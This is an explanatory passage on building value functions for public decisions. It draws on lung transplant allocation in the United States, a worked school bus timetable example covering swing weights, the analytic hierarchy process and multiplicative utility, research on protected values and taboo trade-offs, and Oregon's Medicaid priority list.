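Like the liver score, this one counts only the first five years after a transplant. But it gives children a separate 20 points that a 25-year-old does not get, so children's priority does not depend on what a survival model can estimate.

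The early results were good. Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, compared the first year of continuous distribution with the year before. For every 100 years that patients spent waiting, transplants rose from 281 to 327 (16%), while deaths and removals from the waiting list for being too sick fell from 24 to 17 (29%). The comparison does not adjust for other changes in medical practice, but the results are consistent with what the designers had promised.

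### Why patients with blood type O lost out

Patients of any blood type can receive lungs from a type O donor, but type O patients can receive only type O lungs. The old system generally offered lungs first to patients with the same blood type as the donor, which kept most type O lungs for type O patients. The new score replaced this priority with points.

The score allowed up to 5 points for blood type, but its steep curve reserved most of them for patients who could use hardly any donors. If p is the share of donors a patient cannot use, the curve awards (100^p − 1)/99 of the available points. For type O, p is about 0.5 and the formula gives 9.1%, so a type O patient received 0.455 points out of 100. A type A patient received 0.0455 points. The advantage was far too small to replace the old priority.

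The committee had considered giving type O patients a larger advantage but decided against it, because simulations in 2021 showed them gaining under every version of the score. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) explains that the simulation let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so the predicted gains included transplants that no hospital would carry out. The live system did screen for compatibility, so the error harmed type O patients only through the weights it led the committee to choose.

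In the first three months after the change, transplants fell from 308 to 276 for type O patients and rose for every other blood type. Type O patients made up about half of those waiting but received 35.4% of the transplants, down from 45.8%. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%.

The prediction model, not the value function, omitted a hard limit. Nobody had forgotten type O patients. One purpose of the score was to help people who are hard to match, and the committee had arranged to monitor transplants by blood type. Asking more questions about how much blood type should matter would not have uncovered the mistake, because the answers would have gone into the same faulty simulation. A transplant surgeon reviewing a sample of simulated matches might have seen it at once. After the launch, programme directors reported growing queues of type O patients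 at a listening session on 25 July 2023, less than two weeks after the first monitoring report.

The network proposed a correction in August, took comments for two weeks and applied it on 27 September. Type O patients now received all 5 points, type B patients 2.24 and type A patients 0.30.

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared periods of about six and a half months before and after the score was corrected. After adjustment for differences between patients, the transplant rate for type O rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%), but it was still only about half the rate for type A patients before the correction. They also estimated that if the corrected score had applied from the start, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants in the first period and type A patients about 49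 fewer, with roughly 105 deaths on the waiting list with or without the correction.

A value function that counted only deaths would therefore have given the network no reason to make the correction. Fairness justifies it, because the original score had concentrated losses on people with a trait they could not change. The total concealed this because it looked the same under both versions. OPTN (2025) reports that in October 2025, after the correction, the committee was again looking for ways to shorten the wait for type O patients.

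### Offers out of sequence

Lungs also travelled further after the correction. According to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, the median distance between the donor's and recipient's hospitals was 193 nautical miles in the three months before continuous distribution, 379 in the last three months before the blood-type correction, and 417 in the three months after it. The number of transplant programmes that received an offer before one accepted also rose.

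Staff at an organ procurement organisation, the local body that recovers organs from donors, make those offers by working down the ranked list while the lungs deteriorate. They sometimes leave the list and offer an organ directly to a hospital they expect to accept it, which the network calls allocation out of sequence. This can save an organ that would otherwise go to waste, but it passes over patients who were ahead on the list and may never learn of it.

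Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that 19% of deceased-donor transplants across all organs skipped waiting patients in 2024, six times the rate of a few years earlier. The article cites *The New York Times* for the view that some clinicians were putting favouritism and ease ahead of fairness. In October 2025 HRSA reported that the rise in out-of-sequence allocation correlated with the new lung policy.

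The correlation is weak evidence that the lung score caused the national rise. Lungs are a small share of all transplants and were the first organ to move to continuous distribution, so the rise must have had other causes as well. The score could still have contributed, because it had a term for distance but none for the number of hospitals that staff must contact before one accepts the organ.

This looks like a practical obstacle that only the workers know about. Comparing attributes in pairs can show how much people think distance should count, but it is not designed to find out how many calls a coordinator can make in one night. The coordinators could have provided that information if somebody had asked them to work through a few simulated lists before the launch. They are also stakeholders whose cooperation the system needs, and they withhold it each time they make an offer out of sequence,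 whether for a good reason or a bad one.

### The vote of November 2025

At HRSA's direction, the network's Board asked the Lung Transplantation Committee to propose changes that would reduce out-of-sequence offers. The committee had little time for modelling. Deaths on the waiting list rose when placement efficiency was given more than 15 points, whichever distance scale the committee tried. At 15 points, with a revised scale, lungs travelled much shorter distances and fewer hospitals appeared early in the list. Most of the harm to children and type O patients disappeared, but short patients, who need small lungs, remained vulnerable.

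HRSA's own data showed that out-of-sequence allocation was already falling, and for lungs was approaching its level before continuous distribution. OPTN (2025) records that the committee members unanimously expressed discomfort with making any change, then voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that 15 points and the revised scale would be the most responsible option if the Board insisted on acting at once. On 20 November the Board adopted the 15 points as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2.

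The Board acted despite the committee's unanimous opposition, but it chose the figure the committee had recommended. Opponents often mention the opposition without mentioning that recommendation.

The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026. They increased the weight on distance and reduced the weights on all other attributes by the same proportion, so those attributes kept their weights relative to one another. Under the old weights, moving from the bottom to the top of the efficiency scale could offset 40% of the urgency scale (10 points out of 25). Now it can offset 64% (15 out of 23.6).

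### The arguments over the extra five points

The network expects shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance with the list. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says that the change will not completely end out-of-sequence allocation. Neeraj Sinha, an employee of a member institution who first criticised the change and then partly reversed his view, defends it in the public comments on that page. He argues that a score dominated by urgency rewards hospitals for listing patients when they are extremely ill and keeping them alive by aggressive means, and that more weight on distance might weaken that incentive. He accepts that deaths on the waiting list could rise for a while, but suggests that patients might live longer in total, counted from the onset of their disease. No term in the score covers so long a period, and nobody has yet tested his prediction.

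Fourteen directors of lung programmes in California and Washington State want the change revoked. They cite an analysis by Valapour and colleagues, published in *Chest* on 22 May 2026, which found that West Coast centres already had about 30% fewer donors available to their patients than Midwest centres, after adjustment. Under the new weights, the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed centres more than doubles, and availability falls in every region. The score does not affect the number of donated lungs, so the fall presumably means each patient is in contention for fewer of them, not that fewer transplants will take place. The regional gap is the stronger objection, because the losses fall on people who live near the coast.

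The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation says that federal rules require a patient's place of residence or listing to affect access as little as possible, and that the network has not shown enough benefit to justify letting location matter more.

The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient charity, also objects to the process. In February it told the network that the decision had gone ahead without clear public communication or patient engagement, leaving patients and hospitals uncertain (Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026). Its public appeal, *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026), says that the Board took points from height, antibodies and blood type. The maximum for each of these did fall, from 5 to 4.7, but urgency and survival after transplant lost more, about 1.4 points each.

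A recipient from Iowa wrote that she feared for people who, like her in 1999, live far from a transplant hospital. The score uses the distance from the donor's hospital to the transplant hospital, so the distance a patient must travel does not affect it. Her worry still applies to patients whose nearest transplant hospital has few donors around it.

Consultation began only after the change was in force, with a comment period from 20 May to 3 July 2026. By the final weeks, nearly 350 people had sent comments through a Lung Transplant Foundation page that supplied a ready-made letter. A count of such letters is a better measure of the charity's reach than of how opinion divides among patients. But the programme directors' comment contained regional evidence that the Board had not had in November, and an earlier consultation might well have produced it in time.

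The dispute was still open in the summer. At the Board's meeting on 5 June, a member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, which would help to show whether the lung change was working. HRSA's data lead replied that the figures were still in development (OPTN, 2026). The agenda for 20 August lists no vote on lungs, but it includes a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, which the Board planned to release for public comment in September (OPTN, 2026). The emergency weights expire in May 2027 unless the Board adopts or replaces them first.

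## Building the outcome value function

The dispute over lungs is about five points of weight. Those points mean something only because the network had already chosen which attributes to score and how many points each level of an attribute earns. A school district that wants a better formula than "lowest cost" faces the same choices, and it usually ends up with a weighted sum:

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ), or V = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) for short.

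Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, such as a bus cost of $44m. The *value curve* vᵢ converts that level to a number from 0 (the worst level under consideration) to 1 (the best). The weights wᵢ add up to 1, so V also runs from 0 to 1.

### Ends and means

In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proposes putting "values first". Most organisations start with their options and then look for criteria to compare them, which he calls backward. People who draft air-pollution standards, for example, have usually concentrated on parts per million of pollutants. If they asked stakeholders what they valued, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

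Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, define a fundamental objective as an end in itself for the decision at hand, and a means objective as one that helps to achieve something else. For example, lowering a pollutant's concentration in parts per million is a means to the fundamental objective of health. Confusing the two kinds of objective can hide the best option. Faltings, Pu and Zhang, in *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints*, describe a traveller who needs to arrive by 15:00 and uses a booking tool that asks for a departure time. She assumes the journey takes five hours with a change of planes, so she enters 10:00. The tool never shows her the new direct flight that leaves at 12:30 and lands at 14:30.

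The UK Government Analysis Function (2024), in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, recommends "laddering", a series of "why" and "how" questions. Suppose a mother says she wants no bus before 7:00. Asked why, she says her son would have to wait in the dark. Asked why that matters, she says drivers come round the bend too fast to see him. Her underlying goal is his safety, and asking how else to achieve it might lead to a street light or a stop on the other side of the bend.

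By this test, the district's own attribute, the number of children under 11 who start school before 7:30, is a means. It stands in for sleep and safety, which are what families care about. The district can still defend using it, because planners can count early starts in a proposed timetable but would struggle to predict hours of sleep.

The formula should leave out the means to any end it already includes, or it will count the same concern twice. JPT's *Asset Management* gives the example of a pipeline, where accidents matter because of the deaths, damage and costs they cause. If the district scored both the number of buses and their cost, and the two rose together, a group that gave each a weight of 0.1 would in effect give cost a weight of 0.18 after the weights were rescaled to add up to 1. But residents of a narrow street might dislike the buses themselves, and for them the number of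 buses is an end.

People also leave out many of their own objectives when asked to list them. Bond and colleagues asked business students who were choosing a summer internship to think about their objectives for a week and write them down. The students then saw a list of 29 possible objectives and ticked the ones that mattered to them. On average they ticked 14.8, of which they had thought of only 6.8 themselves. They rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9, against 7.4 for their own. A ready-made list may encourage people to tick too many objectives, but the students gave only 2.9 to an irrelevant objective that the researchers had added to the ratings. A district that relies on an open question at a public meeting should therefore expect to miss many of parents' objectives, and could show parents a list compiled from earlier interviews.

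### Drawing a value curve

The district must set a range for each attribute before drawing its value curve. It uses the worst and best levels among its three timetables: $50m to $40m for cost, 6,000 to 0 for early starts, and 40% to 90% for teenagers who start at 8:00 or later. The Government Analysis Function calls this a local scale, because the available options set its limits. A global scale has limits that do not depend on the options, so it need not change if the district adds a fourth timetable.

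Analysts often draw the curve by bisection, which Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in detail in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*. The analyst asks which level gives half the improvement between the worst and the best. A parent might answer that cutting early starts from 6,000 to 2,000 would be as big an improvement as cutting them from 2,000 to none, so 2,000 has a value of 0.5. The analyst then splits each half in the same way. If the parent answers 3,600 and 900, those levels have values of 0.25 and 0.75, and the analyst joins the five points.

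On this curve, timetable B, with 1,500 early starts, gets a value of about 0.61. A straight line would give it 0.75. Straight lines are quicker and make the arithmetic below easier to follow, but using them means assuming that the first thousand children matter as much as the last thousand.

### Swing weights

To set the weights, the analyst asks the district office to imagine a timetable with the worst level of every attribute: a cost of $50m, 6,000 early starts for young children, and only 40% of teenagers starting at 8:00 or later. The analyst then asks which attribute the office would move from its worst level to its best if it could move only one. The office picks cost, so that swing gets 100 points. It considers the swing for teenagers half as valuable and the swing for young children about a sixth as valuable, so these get 50 and 17 points. Dividing each score by the total gives weights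 of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Asking "How important is cost?" cannot replace this procedure. If the three timetables cost $44.0m, $44.1m and $44.2m, even a very thrifty official should give cost little weight, because the choice hardly affects it. If they cost between $40m and $50m, the same official could reasonably give it most of the weight. UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety matters enormously to them, but it should have little weight if every car on their list is about equally safe.

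In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) say that weights based on importance alone have no mathematical definition. They also found that students said they understood swing weights but then went back to judging importance. They propose a grid with importance along the top and the size of each attribute's range down the side. People place every attribute in a cell before giving it a number. An attribute that is very important and has a wide range must get more weight than any attribute in another cell. The grid also records the reasons for the weights.

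### The scores for three groups

If the value curves are straight lines, the timetables' values for cost, early starts and teenagers are A = (1, 0, 1), B = (0.6, 0.75, 0.8) and C = (0, 1, 0). Three groups might weight these criteria as follows.

| Group | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District office | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | **0.900** | 0.675 | 0.100 |
| Parents of young children | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.300 | **0.745** | 0.700 |
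| Parents of teenagers | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | **0.900** | 0.775 | 0.100 |

For parents of young children, B scores 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.745. The district office and the parents of teenagers both give A 0.900, the office because it wants the saving and the parents because they want the later start. Combining the groups' scores is a separate problem.

Converting weights back into money helps people see what they have agreed to. The office gives a weight of 0.6 to a swing of $10m and 0.1 to a swing of 6,000 children, so it values 6,000 fewer early starts at about $1.7m, or $278 per child. The weights given by parents of young children imply about $11,700 per child. An official who finds $278 embarrassingly low has a reason to revise the weights.

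Some of these rankings are much firmer than others. If the office's other two weights kept their proportions, it would have to triple its weight on early starts, to about 0.31, before B overtook A. The parents of young children would switch from B to C if they moved only 0.05 of weight from teenagers to early starts. They would also switch if they used the curve from the bisection questions, which lowers B to 0.65. A district that reported only "parents of young children prefer B" would hide how close the result is.

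### Changing the range without changing the weights

An analyst might decide that a percentage ought to run from 0 to 100, and redraw the scale for teenagers accordingly. The timetables then get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on that attribute instead of 1, 0.8 and 0. The scores for parents of young children become:

| Scale for teenagers | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 90% | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.300 | **0.745** | 0.700 |
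| 0% to 100% | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.745 | **0.780** |
| 0% to 100% | 0.083, 0.583, 0.333 | 0.383 | **0.754** | 0.717 |

In the second row C wins, although neither the timetables nor the parents' wishes have changed. The new scale is twice as long, so each percentage point counts for half as much as before, and the weight on teenagers has to double to make up for it. Doubling it and rescaling all three weights to add up to 1 gives the last row, where B wins again.

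People do not reliably adjust their importance weights when an attribute's range changes. Fischer (1995) found in two experiments that weights based on direct judgements of importance did not respond to the range. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people adjusted their weights, but by less than the theory requires. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggest in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* that people judge importance with a plausible range in mind and see no reason to revise it when the options change. That would be sensible if the analyst knew this range and used it for the value curve, but the later experiment found no advantage for weights based on people's intuitive ranges.

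### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process, which the lung network used to gather views on its weights, people compare attributes two at a time. *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab and Garlan, 2021) gives the example of a robot that plans its missions. The person compares safety, speed and energy use on a scale from 1 (equally preferred) to 9 (extremely preferred).

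| | Safety | Speed | Energy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 7 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Speed | 1/7 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Energy | 1/9 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The weights are the principal eigenvector of the table, scaled to add up to 1. With only three attributes, a shortcut gives the same answer: each weight is the cube root of the product of the numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the three cube roots.

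The analytic hierarchy process also checks whether the answers are consistent. Safety scores 7 against speed, and speed and energy are equal, so safety should also score 7 against energy, but the answer given was 9. A consistency ratio measures such inconsistencies, and people revise their answers if it exceeds 0.10. In this example it is 0.01. Basic swing weighting has no such check, and Wohlrab and Garlan consider it less precise.

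The method's weakness appears when Wohlrab and Garlan turn the weights into a formula by adding 0.8 times the expected number of collisions, 0.1 times the number of timesteps and 0.1 times the watt-hours consumed. The robot presumably minimises this total, since all three should be kept low. One collision then counts as much as eight timesteps, so the robot would accept a crash in order to finish nine timesteps sooner. Nobody who "very strongly" prefers safety to speed is likely to mean that. The consistency check cannot detect the error, because the comparisons did not specify how many collisions or timesteps were at stake. If the same weights applied to ranges of 0 to 1 collision and 0 to 1,000 timesteps, a collision would be as bad as 8,000 timesteps. The work is at an early stage, and Wohlrab and Garlan say that later versions will need to establish which levels are good enough and treat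 legal safety requirements separately.

An analyst can fix this by including the ranges in the question, for example by asking how much more a fall from $50m to $40m matters than a rise from 40% to 90%. The answers then resemble swing weights and still allow a consistency check. However, the method as people ordinarily use it is less sensitive to ranges than it should be. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* compared four methods in an experiment and found the analytic hierarchy process significantly less sensitive to range than swing weights or direct trade-offs.

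### When adding is justified

A weighted sum is correct only if the attributes do not interact in certain ways. Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote the standard account of the conditions this requires, first circulated as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975). The main condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that trade-offs within any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. If an official would pay $2m to give another 10% of teenagers a later start, she should be willing to pay it whether 6,000 young children start early or none do. With three or more attributes, a person's ranking fits some additive formula if and only if this condition holds.

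Scoring each attribute separately fails in a simple example from Faltings and colleagues. A buyer likes black cars but not black bumpers, because they show scratches. He therefore wants a black car if the bumper is chrome and another colour if the bumper matches the car. No single curve for colour can express this preference, so the formula needs a term for colour and bumper together.

An interaction often means that the list of ends is incomplete. Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, cite Keeney's example in which people's preferences about this year's unemployment and inflation depend on last year's figures. The missing objective may be to minimise job losses, which are a change from one year to the next. In the school district, a father might value a later start for his daughter only if her little brother also starts later, because she walks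 him to school. Adding an attribute for young children who travel alone could remove the interaction.

Even when the main condition holds, the simple bisection question may produce the wrong curves to add. Asking "Which level gives you half the improvement?" assumes difference independence, which means that an improvement in one attribute must be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life at its quality times the square root of its length in years (times a term for consumption, held constant here). Quality runs from 0.2 to 1 and length from 0 to 50 years. This person would naturally say 0.6 if asked for the halfway point in quality.

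Suppose one life lasts two years in perfect health and another lasts 18 years at a quality of 0.4. The value curves give the first life 1 for quality and 0.2 for length, and the second 0.25 for quality and 0.6 for length. Adding these with equal weights gives 0.600 and 0.425, so the short life ranks higher. The person's real values, scaled so that 50 years in perfect health count as 1, are 0.20 and 0.24, so the long life should rank higher. The sum gets the order wrong because it gives full credit for perfect health even when the person has little time to enjoy it.

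A multiplicative form can represent this. For two attributes it is

V = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)v₁v₂,

where k₁ is the value of having the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst. In the example, k is 0 for quality, because perfect health is worth nothing with no years to live, and 0.2 for length. The product therefore gets 0.8, and the formula returns 0.20 and 0.24. When the two constants add up to less than 1, as here, the attributes reinforce each other. When they add up to more than 1, each can partly replace the other, like a crossing guard and a traffic light on the same road. When they add up to exactly 1, the product disappears and the formula is a weighted sum.

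For more attributes, Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives the general version,

1 + kV = (1 + kk₁v₁)(1 + kk₂v₂) … (1 + kkₙvₙ),

in which k takes whatever value makes V equal 1 when every attribute is at its best. It needs no more answers from people than the additive form does, only one curve and one constant for each attribute.

The person in the example does have an additive formula, because logarithms turn products into sums. But the halfway point for quality is 0.447, not 0.6. To find it, the analyst would have to ask at what quality the person would give up as many years to get there from the lowest quality as to go from there to perfect health. Smith and Dyer say that almost nobody does this in practice because it is so hard.

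Analysts instead use the simple question, which some theorists distrust. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who said that if someone asked him to compare the strength of two preferences, he would respond by "asking what it meant". Money can make the question concrete. For example, a doctor might be indifferent between a job in Los Angeles at $100,000 and the same job in Ann Arbor at $120,000. But adding up such salary differences relies on the same independence conditions, and also assumes that the doctor would pay no more for Los Angeles if she were richer. Whichever question they use, analysts should therefore check whether trade-offs between two attributes, or the value of improving one, depend on the other attributes.

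### Value under certainty and utility under risk

So far V has only ranked outcomes that are certain. When outcomes are uncertain, the solver averages V, which is correct only if V also reflects how people feel about risk, making it a *utility function*. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) explains how to measure one. The analyst asks a person which probability p would make them indifferent between getting an outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. That probability is the outcome's utility.

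One method is to build the value function first and then ask about gambles over its scores. Suppose the district office is cautious and its utility is the square root of its value score. A timetable with equal chances of scoring 1 and 0.36 has an average score of 0.68. Its expected utility is 0.8, the same as for a timetable certain to score 0.64. A solver that averaged V would therefore choose the uncertain timetable over one certain to score 0.66, even though the office would prefer the certain one.

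These methods do not require a technical background. Keeney built a utility function with the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts, who had no formal scientific training. Its two attributes were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital lacked and the percentage that expired before use. Keeney also describes how researchers checked utility functions for the safety of aircraft landings, which they had built with 20 US Air Force pilots. They asked each pilot to choose one option from each of forty pairs of landing conditions, compared the choices with the predicted ones, and found the results satisfactory. A district could check its own function this way with a few invented timetables.

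### The objection that values share no common scale

A weight records an exchange that somebody would accept. It specifies how much gain on one objective must "compensate for a lesser achievement" on another, as *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) puts it. Critics doubt that any formula can add a child's sleep and a bus bill, because the two have no common unit. Decision analysts acknowledge the difference, and a summary of Keeney and Raiffa's book, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1994), refers to "vexing trade-offs between incommensurable objectives". They reply that a weight can record the exchange without measuring sleep in dollars.

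They add that a district makes these trade-offs whether or not it writes them down. Leaving teenagers aside, choosing B over A means paying $4m to spare 4,500 children an early start, or about $889 each. Choosing B over C means declining to pay $6m to spare the other 1,500, or $4,000 each. Anyone who picks B has therefore acted as if sparing a child an early start is worth between $889 and $4,000. *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar case about environmental policy, where putting values on several attributes is "problematic, but not doing so is even more so".

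This reply shows that decisions have implied prices, but not that people hold those prices. A parent may be unable to choose between A and C, and still be unable to choose after the district cuts the cost of C by $100,000. If she had valued the two exactly equally, the saving would have made her prefer C. A formula that gives every timetable a single number cannot represent her preferences, because it must rank one timetable above the other or rank them equally.

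How much this matters depends on the decision. The district office prefers A across such a wide range of weights that it does not need a precise one. For the parents of young children, the choice between B and C depends on a difference of 0.05 that few of them could defend, so reporting both timetables would be more honest than naming a winner. A parent who would not accept a 6:10 bus for her seven-year-old at any saving has no exchange rate for the analyst to find, so any weight the district gives her will be wrong. Government Analysis Function also mentions "outranking" methods, designed for cases where a good result on one criterion may not make up for a bad result on another. These methods rank the options but do not measure how much better one is than another.

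## Values that act as limits

A parent who refuses a 6:10 bus for her seven-year-old, however much it would save the district, has stated a limit. The district can write her refusal into its rules in several ways, which lead to different timetables. In each row below, the district otherwise minimises cost.

| Form | Rule for early starts | Result | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
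| Heavy weight | Each early start counts as $10,000 of cost. | C | C costs more than $59m. |
| Threshold | Going over 2,000 early starts adds a charge of $5m. | B | A costs less than $39m. |
| Hard limit | No more than 2,000 children may start early. | B | No saving on A is enough. |
| Strict priority | Choose the fewest early starts, then the lowest cost. | C | A cheaper timetable also has no early starts. |
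| Right | No child starts early unless the parents agree. | C | All 1,500 families affected by B agree. |

A large enough saving can outweigh even a heavily weighted value. It can also outweigh a *threshold*, a level at which the score changes abruptly, unless the district makes the threshold a hard limit. The weakness of a hard limit is that the solver does not distinguish between numbers within it, so 1,999 early starters count the same as none.

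*Strict priority* picks the options that do best on one value and uses the next value only to break ties. Under this rule, the district would pay any sum to spare the last child. This is extreme: the three timetables differ in cost by at most $10m, so any weight above $10m per child would produce the same choices. Unlike a hard limit, strict priority never rules out every option.

A *right* belongs to a person. Timetable B satisfies the limit of 2,000 even if the same farm children start early every year, because the limit covers only how many children start early. If each of those children has a right, the district can't satisfy it by improving the total, although their parents can waive it.

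### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, define protected values as those that people refuse to trade against others, especially money. They propose that these values come from rules about actions, not from a concern with consequences alone. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, summarise the evidence for this. People with a protected value for forests tend to say destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They also say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would make no difference to the forests. A formula that counts hectares misrepresents these people's values because they object to taking part in the destruction.

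Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, report that people are offended by the very question when asked to put a price on their children or on acts of friendship. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested this reaction with students from campus political groups. On a seven-point scale, the students' outrage averaged 2.68 for ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and 4.48 for sales of things like votes, body organs and adoption rights. Libertarians hardly objected to either kind of transaction, so what counts as taboo depends on the community.

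In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In some versions the transplant would cost $1m that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries, which is a taboo trade-off. In others the only available liver could go to Johnny or to an equally sick six-year-old boy, which Tetlock and colleagues call a tragic trade-off. The versions also differed in how long the director thought and what he chose.

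When the choice was between Johnny and money, a director who quickly chose Johnny provoked the least outrage (1.51). One who chose Johnny after long thought scored 3.43, and one who kept the money after long thought scored 5.71. When the choice was between two children, long thought reduced outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. A school district that spends months working out what an early start is worth could therefore anger parents even if it chooses the timetable they want.

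Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. Sometimes the new description is more accurate. The hospital's $1m might pay for doctors who would save other children, but a director who wanted higher salaries could make the same claim.

### How firmly people hold these values

Baron and Leshner asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as dumping factory waste in a river. The students called 57% of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When an interviewer asked for counterexamples, the students thought of one for about half of these, but changed their answer in only 10% of cases.

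In a later experiment, after people tried to imagine a benefit that would justify certain actions, the share of those actions they ruled out absolutely fell from 48% to 34%. The share stayed at about 46% for actions they had not been asked to reconsider. Another experiment asked about a genetically engineered wheat that might kill some people or wipe out wild species. Among answers that ruled out any harm, 43% still approved the wheat when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was one in ten.

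Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". Their results support a more modest conclusion, since about 70% of the absolute refusals in the later experiment remained absolute after being challenged. The experiments also challenged people who refused a trade but did not ask those who accepted one to look for reasons to refuse it. The samples were small, and most of the participants were students.

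*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that people with strong protected values made the same choices however the researchers worded the outcomes, while people with few such values changed theirs with the wording. *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) reports that some people give up a value more readily to prevent a loss than to make a gain. Parents might therefore answer differently depending on whether the district described the $6m as a saving or as the salaries of teachers it would otherwise dismiss.

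Before recording a refusal as absolute, a designer can usefully ask whether the person would accept a small amount or a small risk of what they are refusing. If a parent would accept one early start a year, or a slight chance of one, her objection probably calls for a heavy weight or a less strict limit. If she still refuses, the district has good reason to believe that her refusal is absolute.

Small risks also make it unworkable to put a limit into a formula by giving any violation a score of minus infinity. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utilities are coherent. If every timetable carries some chance that a bus must run early, every timetable has an expected score of minus infinity, and the solver can't rank them. The district would have to limit the probability instead, for example to a 5% chance of more than 2,000 early starts, which means accepting some risk in return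 for something else.

### Oregon's list

In 1989 the Oregon legislature created a commission to rank medical treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The legislature would fund the list from the top down until the money ran out. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan for the state, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the aim was to drop the least important services instead of dropping people. The commission held twelve public hearings and about 50 focus groups, and surveyed 1,001 residents on how badly various symptoms affect health.

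The first list, in 1990, ranked treatments by cost per unit of health produced. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year in full health or a longer period in worse health. *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) shows how this ranking can go wrong. In its example, a treatment that costs $100 and yields 0.01 QALYs ranks equally with one that costs $10,000 and yields 1 QALY, because both cost $10,000 per QALY, even if the first relieves a nuisance and the second prevents a death.

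On the real list, surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) ranked about level with dental caps, although both conditions can be fatal. Treatment for teeth misaligned by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The commissioners found that the list conflicted with their own judgement and withdrew it before it reached the legislature.

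David Hadorn argued in 1991 that better data would not have saved the list, because cost-effectiveness leaves out the *rule of rescue*, people's desire to give the treatment of life-threatening illness more priority than its cost per QALY justifies. If he was right, the formula omitted a value that works more like a priority than a weight.

The data were poor as well. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, was −0.08 for the 1990 list and 0.39 for the 1991 list, made after the commission had abandoned the formula. Because the first list barely reflected cost-effectiveness, its failure is weak evidence against using cost-effectiveness to rank treatments.

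Rating scales probably made matters worse by exaggerating minor complaints. In one survey that Baron and Ubel cite, people rated life with a small, almost painless cyst on the hand at 92 on a scale from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). By that rating, removing 13 such cysts does more good than saving a life.

Baron and Ubel think people also want to change a ranking because, when looking at a list, they notice the benefit to each patient and neglect the cost. They asked volunteers to judge the benefits of 16 treatments, then showed them a ranking calculated from their own answers and the costs. The volunteers wanted to move expensive treatments up, even when each line began with the number of people that the same money would treat. Baron and Ubel advise repeating the procedure more carefully instead of moving items by hand. Yet some of the expensive treatments, such as liver transplants,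 also save lives, and they accept that a rule of rescue may contribute too.

The commission rebuilt the list around 17 ranked categories. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and restore full health came first, maternity care second and infertility services fifteenth. Cost affected rankings only within a category, which gave higher categories nearly strict priority over lower ones. The commissioners then moved some items by hand, a practice Baron and Ubel later advised against.

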